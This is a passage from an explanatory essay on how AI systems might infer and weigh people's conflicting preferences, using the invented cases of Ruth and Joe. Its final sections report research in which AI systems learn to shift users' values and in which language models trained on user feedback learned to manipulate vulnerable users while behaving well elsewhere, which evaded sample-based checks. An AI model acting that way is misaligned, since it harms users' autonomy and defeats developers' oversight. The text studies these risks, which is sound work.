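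The approach also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much they care about it. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues give medicine as a field where such agreement exists. It is less likely in an argument about fairness. One person may mean equal shares and another may mean shares in proportion to effort, so they could want opposite things even if both cared only about fairness.

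## Deciding which of a person's conflicting wants should count

Before weighing one person's wants against another's, someone has to decide what each person wants. Even exact measurements of how strongly the cake buyer wants cake and how strongly she wants to be healthy would not be enough for a machine to determine what to order for her.

A common argument for how to proceed has four premises:

1. People often act against what they would endorse after thought.
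2. Behind these errors, each person has a consistent set of preferences.
3. An observer can recover those preferences from evidence about the person.
4. A machine should serve the recovered preferences, even where they differ from what the person does.

The first premise is easy to accept for at least some behaviour, such as that of smokers who keep trying to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the third fails unless the observer adds normative assumptions. The second and fourth could be false even if the observer knew everything about the person.

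One invented case is hard for every proposal. Ruth is religious and has an AI assistant that picks articles for her. She has told it never to show her arguments that might end her faith. She has also told it that she wants to know the truth, and she is sure God would protect her from doubt if she read the sceptics. About once a month, late at night, she searches for their arguments herself, then closes the page after a few lines.

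### Whether there is a consistent set of preferences to find

Economists call the attempt to remove errors from people's preferences "preference purification". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it treats each person as an inner rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent reasons perfectly and knows what it wants, but the shell gives it poor information and carries out its decisions badly. Their criticism is that purification would work only if people were really built like this, and economists don't believe they are.

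An experiment from 1990 shows the difficulty. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students received the mug first and then said which prices they would accept for it. Their median valuation was $7.12, although both groups could go home with the same things. Already having a mug is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as much, so the difference looks irrational. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

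Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are easy to identify. If several energy suppliers sell the same product and a household picks one that charges more, it has presumably made a mistake, because an observer can rank the offers by price without relying on anyone's opinion. There is no similar way to rank mugs against money or cake against fruit.

Their main argument uses a cafeteria from *Nudge* (2008), in which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend arranging options so that people choose better by their own standards. Thaler and Sunstein call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Suppose a customer called Joe takes either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. To find out which he really prefers, we would have to ask what he would choose if he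 met those four conditions.

Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has all four advantages but feels as Joe does. He knows what each food would do for his health and how much he would enjoy it. But nobody has shown that a correct formula exists for turning those facts into a single ranking. If his reasoning doesn't settle which food to choose, he will still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and taking it breaks no rule of reasoning. His choices may then depend on the display just as Joe's do, in which case Joe's choices aren't errors.

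If we insist that a rational person must always have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up wherever his reasons ran out. Infante and colleagues argue that a ranking invented by an imaginary person would tell us very little about Joe.

Hausman, whose defence of purification Infante and colleagues criticise, replied that one can identify Joe's preference without any inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then those things matter more to him than sweets. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues answer with a fuller version of the story. In front of the mirror, Joe thinks about his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he thinks about life's small pleasures, and if he had brought too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which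 of these attitudes reflects his true self won't help if his answer also depends on where he is when asked.

The story of Joe shows that regret can depend on context, but not that it usually does. A learner could ask Joe many times whether he regretted his choice, when he was hungry and when he was full, after cake and after fruit. If he nearly always regretted the cake and never the fruit, the learner could reasonably conclude that he preferred fruit, however he came to that view. If his regrets depended on the context, there would be no hidden preference for the learner to serve.

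Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers another defence of purification. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasoned her way to them. This removes the need for an inner agent, but a set of attitudes can usually be made consistent in more than one way. Joe would be consistent whether he always preferred cake or always preferred fruit.

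Some sceptics say that people have no settled values, only habits that an observer finds convenient to describe as values. They cite experiments such as one from 1973, in which John Darley and Daniel Batson observed whether seminary students stopped for a man who seemed to need help. Only 10% of those in a hurry stopped, compared with 63% of those who had plenty of time. A learner given data only on the hurried students would infer that they cared little about strangers.

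This is good evidence that a person's values predict her behaviour poorly in some situations. It is weaker evidence that she has no values, because a student who hurries past may be ashamed of it for years. Many wants are also stable. Almost everyone almost always wants to avoid injury and not to lose the people they love. The second premise therefore seems false as a claim about all of a person's choices, but true of some of the most important ones.

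The fourth premise is doubtful even when a person's preferences are consistent. Hausman himself denies that satisfying someone's preferences is the same as making her life go well, since she may prefer something because of a false belief or knowingly sacrifice her own interests. He and Brynn Welch also worry about autonomy, a person's control over her own evaluations and choices. Giving Joe reasons to eat fruit respects his autonomy, but exploiting his tendency to take whatever is at the front does not.

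How much this matters depends on whether the person can speak for herself. Infante and colleagues discuss a method a doctor could use to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, based on her inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The method estimates how far she overweights losses and misjudges probabilities, removes both effects, and bases the choice on the preferences that remain. These may not be what she really wants, but the doctor has to do something. It would be much harder to justify using the same method on a patient who was awake and disagreed with it.

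### Discarding choices made in suspect conditions

An observer could avoid guessing at hidden preferences by relying only on choices that don't conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) define option x as "unambiguously chosen" over option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", such as the layout of a counter, which may affect the person's choice but which a planner treats as irrelevant to her welfare.

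Suppose Joe takes cake when it is at the front and fruit when fruit is at the front, but never takes a stale roll if either is available. The rule ranks cake and fruit above the roll but doesn't rank them against each other. Bernheim and Rangel then suggest ranking more of the options by discarding choices made under conditions that impair a person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out her intentions. If Joe took the cake only when a fire alarm was ringing, the planner could ignore those choices and rank fruit first.

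The rule is attractive because it overrules a choice only when the planner has a specific reason to distrust it, and because it makes no claim about an inner agent. Bernheim stresses that the framework defines welfare directly in terms of choice, without reference to underlying objectives. Thoma (2020) argues that it therefore withstands the criticism that Sugden and his co-authors direct at other versions of behavioural welfare economics. Sugden still maintains that most of the field relies on an inner rational agent.

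The word "never" makes the rule very sensitive to slips, which is a practical weakness if a machine has to apply it. If Joe picks up the stale roll by accident in 1% of his choices, the chance of at least one accident in 500 visits is over 99%, and a single accident is enough to remove the ranking. A designer would have to allow for some rate of error, and so would need the kind of noise model that the rule seemed to avoid.

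More seriously, someone still has to decide which conditions are suspect. A fire alarm is an easy case, but hunger is harder because a hungry person has a better reason to want cake. The list of suspect conditions is a normative assumption, though a fairly modest one that people can inspect and argue about.

Ruth's case shows how much can depend on the list of suspect states. She refuses sceptical articles because she is afraid of them, but searches for them when she is tired. If fear is suspect, the planner discards her refusals and concludes that she wants to read the arguments. If tiredness is suspect, it discards her searches and concludes that she doesn't. If both are suspect, or neither, it has no ranking. She also refuses the articles without knowing what their arguments are. That would normally count as a lack of information, but not knowing is what she has asked for.

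### Asking people to revise their choices

Another way to find out whether a choice was a mistake is to show it to the person who made it. The statistician Leonard Savage did this to himself in 1954, after the Allais paradox had caught him out. He had to choose first between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4. Savage picked 1 and 4, which violated his own theory of rational choice. He then rewrote the gambles as prizes for 100 lottery tickets:

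| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Within each pair, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so only the first 11 tickets should matter. On those tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. Savage concluded that he had made an error and reversed one of his preferences. But the theory only requires the two choices to match, so someone else could study the same table and reverse the other preference.

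Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, turned this kind of reflection into an experiment with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. It had three stages:

- **Choosing rules.** Participants considered six standard rules of rational choice, including transitivity, one at a time. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to make that choice themselves. To check that people weren't just agreeing with everything, the researchers mixed in six meaningless rules and the opposite of each standard rule. The opposite of transitivity was "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A".
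- **Choosing lotteries.** Participants made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which earlier researchers had used to make people break the rules.
- **Revising.** Participants saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and the lotteries they had picked. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict as it was.

Any of these decisions could determine what a participant earned. About 85% of people adopted each standard rule, and about 10% adopted each opposite rule. But wanting to follow a rule did not help people follow it. People who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

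The table shows what people did when they saw that they had broken a rule they had adopted. The last two rows come from a later online experiment with 500 people. It tested only the independence rule, which Savage had broken. Under this rule, if you prefer one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery should not change your preference.

| Rule broken | Changed lotteries to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
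|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as lottery choices that people themselves saw as mistakes. The laboratory comparison with the opposite rules supports this, because people who were just obeying whatever rule was on the screen would have treated a rule and its opposite alike. But online participants did treat independence and its opposite almost exactly alike.

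Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data so that each person who broke a rule counted equally, however often they broke it. They found a reliable difference between a standard rule and its opposite for only two of the six rules. These were transitivity and the rule that someone who picks A from a menu of A, B and C should also pick A from a menu of A and B. They then tested the second rule on 451 new people and confirmed the original findings, with smaller effects.

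For some of the other four rules, there are too few laboratory data to show much. People changed their lotteries in 79% of cases where they had broken the rule of choosing the same way each time, and in 43% of cases where they had broken the opposite rule, but there were only seven cases in the second group. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules. They also cite a 2024 study by Humphrey and Kruse in which people kept violating independence after reading Savage's arguments for it.

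Revision may also create a preference instead of revealing one. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes such methods as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their lotteries to fit independence 36% of the time and dropped the rule 17% of the time. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. Some people may have been deferring to the rule instead of correcting themselves, although Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the correlation is hard to interpret.

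Developers could still use the method where a person's choices clearly conflict and little depends on the result. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) uses a similar procedure to better measure how much investment risk people want to take. An assistant could ask the cake buyer on a Sunday whether she still wants the standing order for cake, given that she has also asked it to help her eat well.

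Asking Ruth to resolve the conflict would itself influence her. To show her the conflict, the assistant would have to point out that someone who wanted the truth, and trusted God to protect her, would have no reason to avoid the sceptics. That is a sceptical argument, and perhaps the first one she reads to the end. The wording of the question could also decide her answer. She will say no if the assistant asks whether she wants to doubt God, but yes if it asks whether she wants to learn the truth.

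### Weighing wants about wants

Ruth's request is partly a **meta-preference**, a preference about which preferences to have or act on. She wants to keep her current preferences. The simple model that divides a person into a reward function and a planner has no obvious way to represent this, because it treats her reward function as given.

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong sketches a way to include meta-preferences. He thinks earlier attempts were too elegant, either ignoring most of what people value or analysing a tiny part of it in great depth. He aims instead for an "adequate" result, which avoids what the person's current values would count as a disaster and gives each of her strong values a strong influence unless her other values firmly oppose it.

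In his scheme, the AI system lists the statements about values that a person might accept. It estimates how strongly she holds each one (its weight) and how far each one counts for or against particular rewards or other values (its endorsement). It then multiplies weights by endorsements and adds up the results to get a single reward function.

In an example with invented numbers, the cake buyer holds "I like cake" with a weight of 0.6 and "I want to be healthy" with a weight of 0.5, so cake wins. But she also holds a meta-preference, "my cravings should count for less", with a weight of 0.8, and it endorses her liking for cake at −0.5. Because values can refer to one another in circles, the scheme puts them in order and lets each one adjust only those after it. If the meta-preference comes before the liking for cake, it reduces that weight to 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If it comes after, the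 weight stays at 0.6. The scheme averages over all possible orders, which gives cake a weight of 0.4, so health wins by 0.5 to 0.4.

The result depends on arbitrary choices. Averaging over the orders halves the meta-preference's effect, and the only reason for doing so is to avoid circular definitions. Armstrong acknowledges making such choices, and he also counts people's own views about how to resolve their values. But those views can't change how the scheme computes the weights, because that method is fixed.

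He also wants the system to take account of opinions that a person hasn't formed yet. His example is someone who has never thought about liposuction. She will oppose it if she first reads that "lazy people can cheat" with it, but favour it if she first reads that "efficient people can optimise" with it. The system therefore averages the weight she would give the matter over many possible futures, leaving out those in which she never thinks about it and those in which the AI system has unduly influenced her.

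For Ruth, the result depends on which futures the system averages over. Suppose that her wish to avoid sceptical arguments has a weight of 0.9 today and her wish to know the truth has a weight of 0.5. The system predicts that in half of the futures it counts, she will lose her faith and her wish to avoid the arguments will have a weight of zero. The average weight of that wish is then 0.45, which is less than 0.5, so the system concludes that she should see the arguments. If it counts only futures in which she stays within her religious community, and in 90% of those she keeps her faith, the average is 0.81 and the system keeps the arguments from her.

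The answer therefore depends on which futures count as natural. Armstrong calls this definition vitally important and says he has yet to establish it. Ruth would probably object to both calculations, because she asked the assistant to help her keep her faith, not to estimate how likely she is to lose it.

### Asking what a better-informed self would want

Predicting how someone's values will change is different from deciding how they should change. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI safety, proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The system would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

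A simple case shows the appeal of counting what a person would want if they knew more. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A machine that handed him box A would satisfy his request but disappoint him. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B, and he would readily agree with the correction once he had looked inside.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that one can idealise a person in many ways, which may lead to different values. She could read first and then talk to friends, or the other way round. She could think for a week or for a thousand years, alone or among people who disagree with her. One could use the procedure she would choose, but her choice may also depend on how much she has already thought. Carlsmith doubts that any fact about her determines the right procedure, so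 she may have to decide for herself how much authority to give the imagined better versions of herself.

Fred's case avoids this objection because every sensible procedure leads to box B. A designer could therefore apply the method only to wishes that many different idealisations agree on, much as Yudkowsky wanted the machine to hold back where they diverge. This would be cautious, but it would leave the machine without guidance when a person is most torn.

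For Ruth, the parts of Yudkowsky's definition conflict with one another. If she knew more, she would know the sceptics' arguments, so the procedure breaks her request from the start, whereas if she were more the person she wished she were, her faith would be unshakeable. The system could model a Ruth who has read the arguments without showing them to the real one. But if it then treats her prayers as a waste of time because the modelled Ruth has stopped believing, it has given the sceptics considerable influence over her life without telling her.

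Armstrong's scheme can include futures in which a person changes herself in the way she wants, which he describes as the first steps of such an extrapolation. He warns that giving more weight to methods like this makes the result more elegant and coherent, but also more likely to lose key parts of what people value.

### Following the norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, argues that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. The paper rejects the other proposals' shared aim of working out a person's true preferences and serving them.

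Human professionals often work this way. A librarian can help Ruth without a theory of what she wants deep down. He finds the books she asks for, leaves out the ones she has asked not to see, and doesn't slip a sceptical pamphlet into them. If she asks whether the library has books that criticise her religion, he tells her the truth. An assistant that followed the same standards would keep her filter on until she asked to have it off, and would never claim that there were no good arguments on the other side.

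Of the proposals, this one gives the most usable answer about Ruth, without settling which of her wants is the real one. The answer sensibly depends on the role of the person helping her. A tutor she had hired to prepare her for a philosophy exam would have to show her the arguments or tell her he couldn't do the job.

However, this partly moves the conflict from inside Ruth to the people who set the standards. Her church might want an assistant to discourage her late-night searches, while her sister, who left the church, might want it to offer a sceptical article now and then. Choosing the norms then raises the same problems as combining the views of people who disagree. Norms can also be unjust. In 1850, a system that followed the accepted norms for a wife's servant would have helped to keep the wife obedient. A system also still has to consider people's wants, because a standard such as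 "be helpful" gives it little guidance unless it knows what someone is trying to do.

Sugden's own alternative also gives up on finding a correct ranking. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) describes it as an "opportunity-oriented framework". The framework would judge an arrangement by what it allows people to choose, whether or not their choices are consistent. For Ruth, this would mean a filter that she can turn on or off at any time. But someone still has to choose the default setting and decide where to put the switch, and the cafeteria example shows how much such details can affect what people do.

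### When the learner changes what it measures

All the proposals become harder to apply if a system can change the wants it is trying to serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll, Stuart Russell and three colleagues extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to people whose reward function changes, partly because of what the AI system does. They show that methods that assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want.

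Suppose the assistant can either keep Ruth's filter on or gradually show her arguments that will end her faith. The invented scores below are for each day of her life:

| What the assistant does | Score by her present wants | Score by the wants she would end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the filter on | 5 | 5 |
| Ends her faith | −10 | 9 |

If the assistant judges everything by her present wants, it will keep the filter on for ever, even if she would later be grateful to have lost her faith. If it judges each day by the wants she has on that day, it has more reason to change her the further ahead it plans. Suppose that changing her mind takes 30 days that score −10 each, that every day after that scores 9, and that every day scores 5 if she is left alone. Over the first 30 days, ending her faith scores −300 against 150 for leaving her alone. Over 1,000 days, it scores −300 + 970 × 9 = 8,430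 against 5,000.

A third rule would allow a change only if both her present and her later wants favoured it. This would protect her faith, but it would also stop a teacher from giving a bored teenager a taste for poetry he doesn't yet want. Carroll and his colleagues compare eight possible definitions of alignment for people who change, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. They conclude there may be no straightforward solution.

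Meta-preferences can make the problem worse. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* points out that a person may reasonably want her future values to agree with those the machine is serving. In the first calculation above, the assistant gave Ruth's wish to avoid the arguments a weight of 0.45, but she will end up with either 0.9 or zero, so the assistant will be serving the wrong values either way. It could close that gap by pushing her towards whatever it had predicted.

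Later work suggests that systems can learn to influence people without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and their colleagues trained language models to get good ratings from users simulated by other language models. The models learned to manipulate users who were open to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of those conversations would have found little wrong. Because the users were simulated, the rates may not carry over to people.

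Leaving someone's views unchanged doesn't always avoid influence either. If the assistant keeps sceptical articles away from Ruth for ten years, it may preserve a faith she would have lost by reading a newspaper. Without the filter, she might have met the arguments at 20 and rejected them, or at 40, after a bereavement, and accepted them. The designer can't call one of these outcomes manipulated and another her own without saying which influences are legitimate, and Ruth and her sister would probably disagree about that.
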